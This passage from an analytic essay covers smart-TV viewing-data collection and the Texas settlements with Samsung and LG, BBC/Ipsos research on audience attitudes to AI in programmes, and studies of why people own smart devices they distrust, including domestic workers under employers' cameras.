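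Within days of suing, Texas won a court order temporarily barring Hisense from collecting ACR data about Texans. The state won a similar order against Samsung on 5 January 2026, but the court withdrew it a day later, as CyberInsider's *Samsung to update smart TV data practices following Texas lawsuit* reports.

Samsung settled on 26 February. It agreed not to collect ACR data without Texans' express consent and to add new consent screens to its televisions (Zuberi, 2026, *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection*). Samsung maintained that its customers could already change their privacy settings at any time, and hoped the new wording would give them "additional reassurance" (FOX 26 Houston, *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*).

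LG followed in May with a settlement that requires it to obtain informed consent, show a pop-up explaining how it may collect and use viewing data, and give owners a clear way to opt out (FOX 26 Houston, *LG to alert smart TV users of data collection*). The cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still pending on 11 May. The state's announcements do not indicate whether televisions outside Texas will get the same screens.

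Private plaintiffs have had less success. Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed most of a proposed class action against Sony, including more than a dozen wiretapping and privacy allegations, but let two claims go ahead.

The Texas agreements should help people like Vincent if the new screens make refusing as easy as accepting. But people setting up a television want to start watching, so they may not give a consent screen much attention. LG's pop-up may work better for people who have owned their sets for a while, unless it appears just as they sit down to watch a film.

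The makers' claims about their defaults also depend on what counts as a choice. Samsung, LG and Amazon told The Verge that ACR is off by default, and Roku said the same of its American sets. Anselmi and colleagues, writing before the Texas suits, described opting in as the default during set-up on the Samsung and LG sets. The companies may have changed their set-up screens since then. The two descriptions could also both be accurate if ACR is off until somebody presses a large "accept all" button and nearly everyone presses it.

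Refusing to answer questions about this is likely to increase distrust. Of the 11 companies that The Verge approached, seven replied. Hisense did not respond to five attempts, and Panasonic, Sony and Vizio answered none of the 17 questions. Samsung said that its televisions do not capture or store screenshots or video recordings, but according to its Hong Kong privacy policy, a set "transfers video snippets or TV tuner information" to determine what people watch. The two statements may be compatible if a "snippet" does not count as a recording, but an owner who read both would probably not be reassured.

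### Cheaper sets and advertisements matched to emotions

Manufacturers have a reasonable argument for collecting the data, because they use it to recommend programmes and measure audiences as well as to sell advertising, and the income helps keep televisions cheap. A cheaper set is a fair exchange only if buyers understand what they are giving up. *Why Smart TVs Track What You Watch*, from the product-testing site RTINGS, therefore examines how meaningful owners' consent is as well as whether the privacy settings work.

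The volunteers did not know they could limit the data collection, and the Chicago participants were unsure what it covered, so their buying the televisions is poor evidence that they agreed to the exchange. Buyers could show their preference if shops sold the same model with ACR and, at a higher price, without it. If viewing data earned a manufacturer £10 a year, for example, and the set lasted seven years, the version without ACR would cost £70 more. Gary would probably buy the cheaper one, and Olga might pay the extra. Better recommendations are a weaker justification for ACR in a household that uses its television only for a games console, because ACR can still identify the game but the household never looks at the recommendations.

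In April 2025, LG's advertising business announced a partnership with Zenapse, an American company whose AI model is meant to match advertisements to viewers' emotions and personalities. The companies planned to infer these from viewing data and the emotional content of programmes, without filming viewers. After a sad film, for example, a household might see a gentle advertisement about family instead of a loud one about cars.

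This is closer to adaptive media than ordinary targeting is, because the system tries to respond to how people feel. It also avoids the face scan that alarmed visitors to the caravan, but it may be harder to notice, and therefore to refuse, than a robotic arm with a camera. The inference is also rather shaky, because a cheerful person may enjoy a sad film, and people watching together may feel differently about it.

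Owners can turn off ACR and personalised advertising, but these are often separate settings. On Roku's sets, personalised advertisements continue after the owner turns ACR off, so someone who had finally found the ACR setting might conclude that it did nothing.

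## BBC audience workshops: where people accept AI in what they watch

In two rounds of research for the BBC, Ipsos asked people how they would feel if generative AI, which produces text, pictures and sound, helped make programmes or adapted them to the viewer. Participants mostly welcomed AI that recommended a film or edited its trailer, but did not want AI to write the film.

### Nearly 30 ideas to discuss

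The BBC's *Embedding the Audience* (2024) covers the first round of workshops. In November 2023, Ipsos held 15 two-hour workshops with ten people in each: six in the UK, seven in the United States and two in Australia. Most took place online. The 150 participants were aged 18 to 65, and Ipsos ran separate workshops for people who were more and less familiar with digital technology. Ipsos therefore included people who were not at ease with technology, whereas the caravan team recruited at a media centre and a digital festival.

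The BBC's charts list nearly 30 uses of AI in audio, video and news, from a personalised radio station to an AI newsreader who looks human. Participants discussed modest uses first and then ones in which AI did more, so that they had time to get used to the idea and change their minds. But a show made entirely by AI may have seemed more extreme than if it had come first, because participants had already heard several milder ideas to compare it with.

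Workshop participants imagined each use of AI from a description, without trying a system that claimed to know them. This let them consider far more uses than visitors to the caravan, who experienced one system. But people who hear about a radio station that learns their tastes may picture a good playlist and overlook the record of their habits behind it. Participants objected more strongly when asked to imagine AI in their own favourite audio programmes. Similarly, the people discussing Donald's automated house found more wrong with it once they imagined living there.

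### From trailers to scripts

How people reacted to a use of AI depended on how much of the work it did and whether a human supervised it. The subject also mattered, as people were most relaxed about audio and most wary of AI in news. These were the main reactions to video in 2023:

| Reaction | Uses of AI | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly accepted | Recommendations, personalised trailers and summaries, putting one's own avatar into a show or game | They resemble existing services and make it easier to find something to watch |
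| Accepted by some, or with conditions | Ideas for scripts, editing, special effects, animation, changing a character's appearance | They could save money or make casts more diverse, but might cost jobs or go against the director's intentions |
| Mostly refused | Writing whole scripts, producing and directing a show, lifelike AI actors and newsreaders | They would replace human creativity, produce poor programmes or trick the audience |

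Participants would accept a personalised trailer only if it represented the programme fairly, because they did not want to be lured into watching something they would otherwise have skipped. Many would let AI suggest storylines for reality television but were less comfortable with it doing so for a major drama. They also minded a fully AI-generated video less on YouTube or TikTok than on prime-time television.

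In news, participants accepted audio versions of written articles and automated reports of sports results. They wanted a human to check headlines and translations. They objected to AI writing and publishing articles on its own, because a mistake could spread widely before anyone corrected it. One person thought a robot might report a baby's death without any sensitivity, which a journalist would be unlikely to do.

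Some participants expected AI-written drama to be bad because software has no experience of life. They might change their minds if an AI script moved them. Others cared about who had made a programme. One British participant liked certain authors "because of their mind", and people expected to feel betrayed if they enjoyed something and later learned that AI had made it. Better AI writing would not resolve this objection and could make the sense of betrayal worse.

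Participants also had little faith that technology companies would introduce AI safely. They wanted regulation, human control and labels on AI-made content. According to the trade publication IBC, Peter Archer, who led the BBC's work on generative AI, said audiences were likely to hold public broadcasters to a particularly high standard. The BBC summarised their wishes as three demands: show the value of AI, put people first and be transparent. Archer said these supported principles the BBC had already adopted. The BBC had chosen both the subject and how to summarise the answers, which may partly explain the match, though it doesn't make the demands wrong. The caravan team also arrived at requirements close to the principles it had started with.

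### What changed by 2025

For the second round, in April and May 2025, Ipsos surveyed 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75 and held six online workshops. The BBC's *Generative AI and Audiences* reports 36 workshop participants, though a table in its appendix gives 60.

Generative AI had become much more familiar. In the survey, 58 per cent of people had used it and 35 per cent used it every week, up from about one in ten a year earlier. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a summary of the findings, gives three figures for attitudes to AI in media:

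- 58 per cent said it made them nervous.
- 70 per cent preferred human-driven films.
- 78 per cent preferred human-written online news.

Only the first of these comes from the survey for the BBC. The full report attributes the other two to the Ipsos AI Monitor, a separate survey of adults in Great Britain. The first report gave a figure of 65 per cent for the UK, but it came from a question about products and services using AI in general, not about media, so the difference does not show that people had become less nervous.

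Preferring human-driven films also doesn't mean refusing to watch any others. The 70 per cent were not choosing between a film that is the same for everyone and one that adapts to them, so the figure doesn't measure what people think of adaptive media.

People in the workshops had become more comfortable with some supporting uses of AI. They now saw AI special effects and animation as a natural development of computer graphics, and they were more willing to accept AI background music in podcasts, because the presenter was their reason for listening. They had also begun to warm to AI-written headlines, as long as a journalist had researched and written the article.

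Participants had become less comfortable with other uses. In 2023, they had accepted AI as a source of ideas for podcasts, but now they worried that presenters would rely on it too much. They rejected AI commentary on live sport more firmly, because they valued the commentator's experience and banter. In video, they still feared for people's jobs, but worried more that stories would lose their emotional depth.

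Six small groups are too little evidence for the BBC's claim that repeating some of the scenarios let it measure directly how opinions had changed, especially as the first round combined participants from three countries. The BBC also exaggerates at least one change. Participants in 2023 were already uncomfortable with AI pictures of real events and had reservations even about AI filler images, yet the BBC describes AI images in news as a lower-stakes use that year.

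More recent figures suggest that people can use AI a great deal without wanting it to produce their news. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries, including the UK. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 38 per cent of the survey's respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 per cent in 2025, but only 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. The labels that the BBC's participants had asked for were still uncommon. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 24 per cent had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week.

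### Making a programme and tailoring it

The most important change for adaptive media was in attitudes to personalised AI radio. In 2023, participants were quite comfortable with the idea. A few mentioned privacy, but participants generally felt that companies already had their data and might as well use it to give them something better. By 2025, participants found a fully personalised station, with news, advertisements and local updates, too invasive. They thought it would gather too much information about them and offer little in return. Part of this change could be due to how the station was described, since the 2023 version may have sounded more like a music service.

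This objection has nothing to do with whether AI can write or present a programme. A station could use human presenters and journalists throughout and still need a detailed profile of each listener to decide what to play. Making a programme with AI and using AI to tailor it are therefore separate choices, and can be combined in four ways:

| | The same for everyone | Tailored to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
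| **People make it** | An ordinary television drama | A drama with several endings that people wrote and filmed, from which AI chooses |
| **AI makes it** | A fully AI-generated series | A channel that generates programmes about each viewer, as in Google's patent filing |

Most objections in the BBC's research, such as lost jobs and a lack of lived experience, apply to the bottom row. Most objections from the caravan, such as profiling and the loss of a common programme, apply to the right-hand column. Both sets of objections would apply to the Google channel.

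Suppose that in the café drama a composer writes both pieces of music, the director approves both closing shots, and AI only decides which household gets which. This should satisfy someone who wants drama to come from people, but not someone who objects to being profiled. If AI instead wrote the script and every household saw the same version, the person who objects to profiling might be content, but the one who wants drama made by people would not. Neither a "made by humans" label nor a switch that turns off data collection would reassure both.

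Some participants liked the idea of changing characters' appearance to make casts more diverse, but others felt that swapping one actor for another could undermine a director's reasons for casting someone or the point of the story. Their objection would apply to software that altered a finished film, but not to versions the director had planned.

Neither AI personalisation nor AI directing consistently bothers people more. An earlier Ipsos poll, cited in the BBC's first report, found 59 per cent of people uncomfortable with AI personalising social media content and 46 per cent with AI "directing media". In the workshops, however, people readily accepted personalised trailers and refused AI directors. They may have thought of a trailer as a convenience and of a social media feed as a way of influencing them.

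When Crabtree and colleagues compare their own findings with the 2023 workshops, they write that participants saw the personalisation of broadcast content as "much more challenging" than AI's role in production. In the BBC's report, however, that phrase describes producing news with AI, in contrast to personalisation, which audiences were open to. Armstrong, Nugent and colleagues make the same contrast in *Embedding the audience*, Ipsos's summary of the study.

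People who are open to personalised services may still not accept an adaptive drama. The BBC found that people accepted limited personalisation of video, but many thought going further could undermine human connection. The uses it lists do not include a drama whose music or ending changes to suit the viewer, so the workshops do not show how people would have reacted to a calm description of what the caravan pretended to do.

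*AI Grows Up*, a later, undated Ipsos article, still treats personalisation as a possible benefit, advising media companies that audiences welcome it if it is useful and does not make programmes less accurate or authentic. That condition is easy to meet when personalising a list of recommendations but harder when personalising the programme itself, because viewers who see different versions may disagree about which one is authentic.

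### Richer answers or more frightened ones

Crabtree and colleagues argue that the workshop participants' reflections were "not as rich" as those of the caravan's visitors, nor as deep or far-reaching. They acknowledge that the workshops covered a broader subject, but also credit their own method for the difference.

The caravan interviews produced more detail about data than the workshop remarks that the BBC published, which include nothing like the command to "forget everything about me" or the worry about company A selling itself to company B. But Crabtree and colleagues were comparing their own full transcripts with short quotations that the BBC had selected for a report to the media industry. The 15 workshops lasted 30 hours in total, an average of 12 minutes per participant, including the moderator's speaking time. The caravan interviews probably came to about nine minutes each. Without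 the workshop transcripts, nobody can tell which conversations were richer.

The questions also differed. The caravan's interviewers asked several times about controlling AI and personal data, while Ipsos asked how comfortable people were with AI doing particular media tasks. Unsurprisingly, the workshop participants said more about those tasks, including whether a performer had consented to the use of their voice, what makes a good commentator and who would lose work. The caravan study's findings barely mention employment, even though most of the interviews took place at a centre of television production.

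A frightening experience, such as watching a camera come out of a cupboard, could also make people say more without making their answers a better guide to what they would do at home. The person who warned about "the degradation of our own free will" raised a more far-reaching concern than the workshop participant who said an AI newsreader would be "a bit strange", but both might refuse the technology, or both might get used to it.

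Some people feared AI without having encountered the caravan's talking machine, which was modelled on HAL. One British workshop participant associated AI with "death, destruction", an American almost felt that it would replace the human race, and several participants mentioned *Terminator*. Ipsos had studied films beforehand, and its moderators may have encouraged such answers if they brought films up.

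People in the workshops talked about fears of unemployment, false news and machines taking over, while visitors to the caravan feared machines that watch people and analyse their behaviour. The caravan had just appeared to do this to them, so the staging may have influenced what people feared more than whether they were afraid.

It is harder to explain why most of the caravan's visitors did not want adaptive media at home, while workshop participants a few months later were relaxed about personalised radio. The voice and the robotic arm may have put the visitors off. But visitors also learned much more in the caravan about the data such a system might use, and they might have been just as reluctant if they had read this in a leaflet. Visitors to the Living Room and the 2025 workshop participants were also reluctant, though neither group had met a machine like HAL. The workshop participants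 had only a description of the radio station.

A calm description can also mislead, by making a system sound more harmless than it is. Ipsos could test for this quite cheaply by describing the same radio station to two sets of groups and telling only one of them what it records, how long it keeps the data and who receives them. If approval fell sharply in the groups with the fuller description, the lack of those details would explain much of the earlier enthusiasm.

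## Whether distrust keeps the devices out of the home

Many people who distrust household AI already own some of it. For example, most people interviewed at the Living Room of the Future had connected devices and worried about data privacy. Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations*, surveyed 35 device owners who were about to see what their devices sent over the internet. Fifteen of these owners disagreed that the devices handled personal data with their best interests in mind. A visitor to the caravan who told an interviewer that they would not have adaptive media at home might therefore own it in five years anyway.

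### Four explanations for owning what one distrusts

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do, though the concept does little to explain that gap. In its strong form, the idea is that stated concern predicts behaviour poorly, so someone who worries about data collection is about as likely to buy a smart speaker as someone who doesn't.

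In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) summarise benefit-risk accounts, also called the privacy calculus, as treating disclosure as a trade-off between expected benefits and perceived risks. On this view, there is no paradox when someone dislikes a camera's data collection but buys one to look after a frail parent, because the parent's safety matters more to them.

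In *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019), American communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow argue that many people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to, and that giving up is a reasonable response. They add that companies encourage this resignation by making their practices hard to understand. Someone who is resigned in this way has not judged the exchange of data for services to be fair, even if they press "accept" every time.

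Fear may also fade with familiarity, as P4M in the caravan study said it did with new devices.

All four explain why distrustful people own devices, but they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Privacy paradox | Owners and non-owners express much the same concern |
| Benefit against risk | People accept a device they find useful and refuse one they don't, even if both collect the same data |
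| Digital resignation | People who dislike the data collection would take a way out if it were easy and they believed it worked |
| Familiarity | Unease falls over time, even if the device stays the same and its owner gains no more control |

More than one of these reasons can apply to the same person. Someone may have bought a speaker because it was useful, accepted a television's data collection because no set on sale came without it, and got used to both.

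### What buyers weigh

*User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy* (2018) reports interviews with 11 smart-home owners, whose wish for convenience and connectedness largely determined what they did about privacy. As the benefit-risk account predicts, their opinion of an outside party that collected their data, such as a manufacturer or an advertiser, depended on whether they thought they benefited from it.

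But the same owners trusted manufacturers to protect their privacy without checking that they did, and did not realise how much software can infer from devices that have no camera or microphone. People may well weigh benefits against risks, but an owner who doesn't know what smart lights can reveal can't take that risk into account.

Distrust over privacy kept some people in Lau and colleagues' study from buying a smart speaker, which is evidence against the strong form of the paradox.

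How researchers ask also affects how much privacy seems to matter. Khatun and colleagues contrast two earlier studies by Pardis Emami-Naeini and others. In interviews, most people who had bought connected devices said privacy and security had not been a major consideration when they bought them. In an online survey, people were more willing to buy a device if they knew it would not keep or share their data. Khatun and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should study real users in real homes. But the survey also gave people information that is rarely on the packaging, and the buyers might have cared more about privacy if a label in the shop had told them the same thing.

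### Handing household tasks to AI

Wheeler and colleagues tested the benefits and the risks together in a survey of 289 US adults between April and July 2026. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. The household tasks included adjusting a home's lights, temperature and energy use. People rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it were able to do the whole task, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). The average for household tasks was 2.09, close to "a moderate amount". The average was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

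People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI, expected to save money or had already used AI for the same task. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, went with about half a point more delegation. Concern about privacy made practically no difference once the other answers were taken into account.

This is only tentative evidence of the privacy paradox. If worry about data makes people trust an AI less, and lower trust makes them delegate less, then worry about data will add little to a model that already includes trust. Everyone in the survey had also used AI before, so it missed people who avoid AI altogether. And respondents stated a preference about an imaginary agent, which is no closer to a purchase than an interview answer is.

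Privacy concern was equally high for personal finance and emotional support (3.32 out of 5), but people were willing to hand over noticeably more of their finances (2.07) than of their emotional support. Something besides privacy evidently made them reluctant to hand over emotional support. In the open answers, most people who discussed emotional distress wanted the AI to work with them rather than take over.

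Wheeler and colleagues emphasise "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work but a human makes the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to work alone but to ask "for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, participants explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or overrule in only 8.8 per cent of the usable answers. Nobody had asked them about approval, so many may have taken it for granted. Still, judging by this figure, people seem to demand control less often when they describe what they want in their own words than when an interviewer raises the subject, as the caravan's interviewers did.

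### Constant or occasional, speech or video

Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked more directly about data in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*. In April 2026, they surveyed 200 US adults about agents that can read a social situation, including home robots. Participants chose what they would let a home robot use and store: speech or video, either all the time or only while they were interacting with it. They answered separately for autonomous and remotely operated robots, and for local and cloud storage.

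Participants preferred speech to video, local storage to the cloud, and a robot that ran itself to one with a human operator who could see the data. These preferences held in every matching pair of options. The best and worst cases for each kind of sensing were therefore:

| What the robot senses | Who runs it and where the data go | Participants willing |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, during interaction only | Runs itself, stored locally | 76.5% |
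| Video, during interaction only | Human operator, stored in the cloud | 42.0% |
| Speech, all the time | Runs itself, stored locally | 23.0% |
| Video, all the time | Human operator, stored in the cloud | 4.5% |

The timing of the monitoring mattered more than all other factors combined. More people would let a remote operator watch them on video during an interaction than would let a robot listen all day and keep the recordings at home. Manufacturers who promise local processing therefore address a real concern, but perhaps not the biggest one.

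Adaptive television is hard to classify. A camera that tracks faces throughout a film is on for two hours, which sounds like constant sensing, but viewers might think of the whole film as the interaction. They would be less likely to accept a camera that stayed on after the credits. The survey participants also had little experience to go on, since 72.5 per cent had never used a robot.

Mathur and colleagues found that people supported the agents for others more than they wanted them for themselves. The difference averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 and appeared in all 12 situations in the survey. The difference need not reflect distrust, because someone whose parents are young and healthy has no use for an agent that detects falls. But interviewers will probably get more favourable answers if they ask whether adaptive media is a good idea than if they ask people whether they want it in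 their own home.

### After people see what their devices send

Khatun and colleagues directly tested what people do when a device confirms or disappoints their expectations. They used IoT Inspector, a free program that shows how often the devices in a home send data and to which internet addresses. The 35 people in their field study answered questions before and after exploring the report on their own devices for at least five minutes. Afterwards, 28 agreed that most of their expectations about how the devices handled data had proved correct.

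Khatun and colleagues treat this answer as a measure of whether people's trust was confirmed. But only 11 of the 35 had trusted the devices beforehand, and nine had been neutral. At least eight of the 28 who said the report was what they had expected must therefore have distrusted their devices. Seeing the data probably confirmed their distrust.

The second study was an online experiment with 132 American owners of a smart speaker, television or camera. Each owner saw what looked like an analysis of their own device, which the researchers later told them they had made up. Half of the owners saw reports showing about ten times as much traffic to advertising companies as the reports shown to the other half.

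Some of the written answers clearly express resignation. Of the 130 people who answered, 77 said the report matched their expectations, but for different reasons. Forty-one already knew about such practices, and 20 were pleasantly surprised that there was not more advertising traffic. Another 15 saw the data sharing as routine or unavoidable, including one who thought that people are "almost never given a choice". Eleven of those 15 had seen the report with more advertising traffic. A questionnaire that asked only whether the report matched expectations would have grouped the people who felt resigned with those who were pleasantly surprised.

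On average, the larger amount of advertising traffic did not significantly reduce people's intention to keep using their devices. In both studies, people intended to keep them if they thought the benefits made up for the risks to their data. This supports the benefit-risk account, but not very strongly, because asking people whether a device is worth it is close to asking whether they will keep it.

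In the experiment, participants who were more concerned about data collection were more willing to block some of the traffic when given the choice. This willingness to act when there was an easy way to do so fits digital resignation better than the strong form of the privacy paradox. The field study found no such link with general privacy concern, but it was small, and its participants had all sought out a privacy tool. Most were already quite concerned, so there was less variation in concern with which to detect a link.

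Neither study shows what people did next. Participants answered the questions minutes after the report, and choosing to block traffic only recorded that they wanted it blocked. Nobody checked a month later whether the person who objected to the advertising traffic had changed a setting or unplugged the television.

### People who had no say

All four explanations are harder to apply to bystanders, because someone else bought the device. A nanny who works under an employer's camera has not weighed its benefits against its risks, and we can't tell from her presence in the room whether she accepts it.

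*They Didn't Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids* compares interviews with 25 American nannies and 16 parents who employed nannies. Most of the nannies were comfortable with their employers' smart speakers and televisions, which were there for reasons unrelated to the nannies. Their views on indoor cameras varied more, since a camera was often there to watch them. Nannies often hesitated to ask about cameras, and parents assumed that the nannies didn't care.

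The parents took silence for acceptance, and a researcher who counted complaints could make the same mistake. *Balancing Power Dynamics in Smart Homes*, a related paper by Julia Bernd and colleagues on childcare workers and cameras, found that workers' attitudes often depended on how employers used the recordings. A nanny may accept a camera used to find out who broke a vase but object if her employer uses it to time her breaks.

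People who live with a device, and not only employees who work around it, can be partly bystanders to it. In a survey of 1,459 people in Germany, Mexico, the UK and the US (abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository), women and non-binary participants had less control than men over how devices were set up, even when they used them most. Participants were generally more concerned about devices in their own homes than in other people's, except for video cameras, especially unknown ones.

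### Eighteen domestic workers in the UK

Domestic workers who also have devices of their own are a better test, because the same person is powerless in one home and has some choice in another. He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 such workers in the UK, including nannies, for an average of 74 minutes each for *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*. The title's comparison to the all-seeing enemy in *The Lord of the Rings* came from one of the workers, P4.

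All 18 workers were concerned about employers' cameras, and AI features added to the concern. Some cameras could detect a baby crying, and workers feared that employers would use the alerts to measure how quickly they responded. P15 was holding a crying baby when the camera turned to face her. She said of such cameras, "It feels like it's watching what kind of person I am". Visitors to the caravan had a similar objection to a machine describing what they were like, but P15's employer could act on such a description.

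Workers worried about the data that smart speakers stored. P15 found that an employer's speaker still held data about a previous worker and wondered, "if her name is still stored, what about mine?" Some employers also asked workers to check what children had been saying to the speaker. P15 felt that this intruded on the child as well as on her.

He and colleagues count domestic workers' placement agencies among the threats. Participants said that agencies put employers' interests first and offered no training on privacy. Contracts might mention "CCTV" or "security systems" but not that a camera could analyse sounds or how long the employer would keep the recordings. Some migrant workers felt unable to refuse a job in a heavily monitored house because they could lose their income or their visa.

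Participants also saw some benefits in cameras. Many thought a recording could prove that they had done their work properly, or settle a disagreement with a child about what had happened. P2, who worked for a government official with more than 20 cameras and a team of bodyguards, felt "100% secure". Some participants also had a little influence. P3 complained about a camera in the bedroom and another covering the bathroom, and something was done about it.

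### What the workers installed at home

Many people who spent their working days among these devices were more careful with them at home, which suggests that familiarity does not always reduce fear. P17 turned off motion detection on newly bought cameras to avoid recreating the feeling of being watched at work. P13 moved a doorbell camera, limited its face recognition and put stickers on the front door to warn passers-by. P15 turned off face recognition and either avoided voice assistants that are always listening or kept them in shared rooms. She did not want "any device that might be recording without me noticing" in her bedroom.

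The workers did not reject the technology altogether. P3 put a camera in a parent's home to help with care, and P7's family used footage to show a delivery company that it had left a parcel in the rain. This fits the benefit-risk account well, though the workers had also learnt about some of the risks at first hand. The 11 owners interviewed in 2018 trusted manufacturers without checking, whereas P15 had seen what a smart speaker stores after somebody leaves.

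The same workers who put up with cameras at an employer's house changed the settings when they could, so their apparent acceptance at work was a poor guide to what they wanted. This fits what Draper and Turow's argument implies about people who have a real choice.

Workers had more control at home, but not full control. Only P7's father could manage the family's cameras or delete recordings, because "he sees himself as the head of the family". Several workers also suspected that devices kept listening after they had turned a feature off.

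These interviews show how distrust can change what people do with a device, but not how often it stops them from getting one. He and colleagues recruited only people who already used smart devices at home, so a worker whose experience had put her off them completely could not take part. Participants may also have described themselves as more careful than they are, and the researchers did not check anyone's settings. Many of the most striking remarks come from one participant, P15.

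### Three years later in Jordan

To test whether fear fades, researchers have to interview the same people again, which they rarely do. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) compares 30 interviews held in Jordan in 2022 with 28 from 2025. The interviewees were domestic workers, the households that employ them, policymakers, labour-law experts and activists. Sixteen people took part both times.

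In 2022, workers said they were uncomfortable with the monitoring, and some tried to question or negotiate it. By 2025, they mostly adjusted their behaviour to it, but some were still uncomfortable. One returning worker, W01, said, "I feel like I can't relax", and another, W02, said, "I cannot say anything". An employer could easily mistake the change in behaviour for a sign that workers had got used to the cameras. An activist explained that "what appears as acceptance is often survival".

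Under Jordan's sponsorship system, migrant domestic workers cannot resign, change employers or leave the country without their employer's written approval. Complaining is therefore risky, and a worker who has complained once without success has little reason to try again. By 2025 the workers' objections had faded, but they seem to have remained uneasy.

The study cannot isolate the effect of familiarity, because homes had more devices in 2025 than in 2022 and the monitoring had become more continuous. Jordan had also passed a data protection law in 2023, and some employers argued in their own favour that it did not forbid cameras in the home. Only four of the seven workers interviewed in 2025 had also taken part in 2022. Even so, the study is a good reason not to treat a drop in complaints as proof that people no longer mind.

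### Which explanation fits whom

The benefit-risk account fits people who had a real choice. It explains why owners of smart speakers and cameras bought them, why some people went without, and why the UK workers kept a camera but turned off its face recognition. It works less well for people who don't know what a device can infer, since they might choose differently if they knew.

Digital resignation fits people who wanted the product but not the data collection that came with it, such as smart television owners who felt forced to accept the terms. It also fits the caravan visitor who spoke of giving up the fight, though perhaps not P3M, who spoke of a covenant. The term is too mild for domestic workers in an employer's house, who may lose their home or visa if they refuse. Draper and Turow wrote about consumers and companies, and a consumer who refuses a company's terms does not usually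 face that risk.

The idea that familiarity reduces distrust has the weakest support. Familiarity may ease small shocks, such as a camera coming out of a cupboard, and Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had used AI for a task wanted to delegate more of it. But people who already like AI are also more likely to have tried it, so the survey doesn't show which came first. The UK workers, who knew the devices well, became more cautious.

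The privacy paradox is most useful as a warning that asking people whether they care about privacy in general reveals little about what they will buy. Researchers should learn more by asking about a particular device, at a particular price, with the camera on or off.

Whether distrust keeps adaptive television out of the home depends a lot on how companies sell it. People can easily refuse an optional extra, but if nearly every new set included the technology, many of the caravan's visitors would probably end up owning it without having changed their minds.

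### From an interview answer to a purchase

None of these studies tracked what the interviewees later bought. A study that did would have to ask people who are about to replace their television what they expect to gain from adaptive features, which data they would mind sharing and with whom. It would then have to record what they chose in a shop that sold the same set with and without those features.

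Fifty people would be too few. Suppose that 30 per cent of trusting shoppers and 20 per cent of distrustful ones would buy the adaptive version. With 25 people in each group, the researchers would expect seven or eight trusting shoppers and five distrustful ones to buy it, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80 per cent probability of detecting the difference, they would need about 290 people in each group.

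Researchers could also test whether, after the purchase, distrustful people put up with data collection because they are resigned to it or because they have become used to it. They could give a randomly chosen half of the buyers a simple off switch for data collection that an independent laboratory had tested. If resignation is the explanation, many of the distrustful buyers who get the switch should use it. If familiarity is, unease should fall in both halves within a few months. Researchers would need to ask about unease and check the settings separately, since somebody can leave a camera on and still dislike it. They would also have to interview everyone in the home in private, including any nanny or cleaner.

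The most distrustful people might refuse to join a study that monitors their television. In the field study by Khatun and colleagues, 152 people completed the first set of questions and only 35 the second, although the two groups had given similar answers at the start. Asking participants to send a photograph of their settings screen, instead of installing software that reports on them, might keep more of the distrustful ones in the study.
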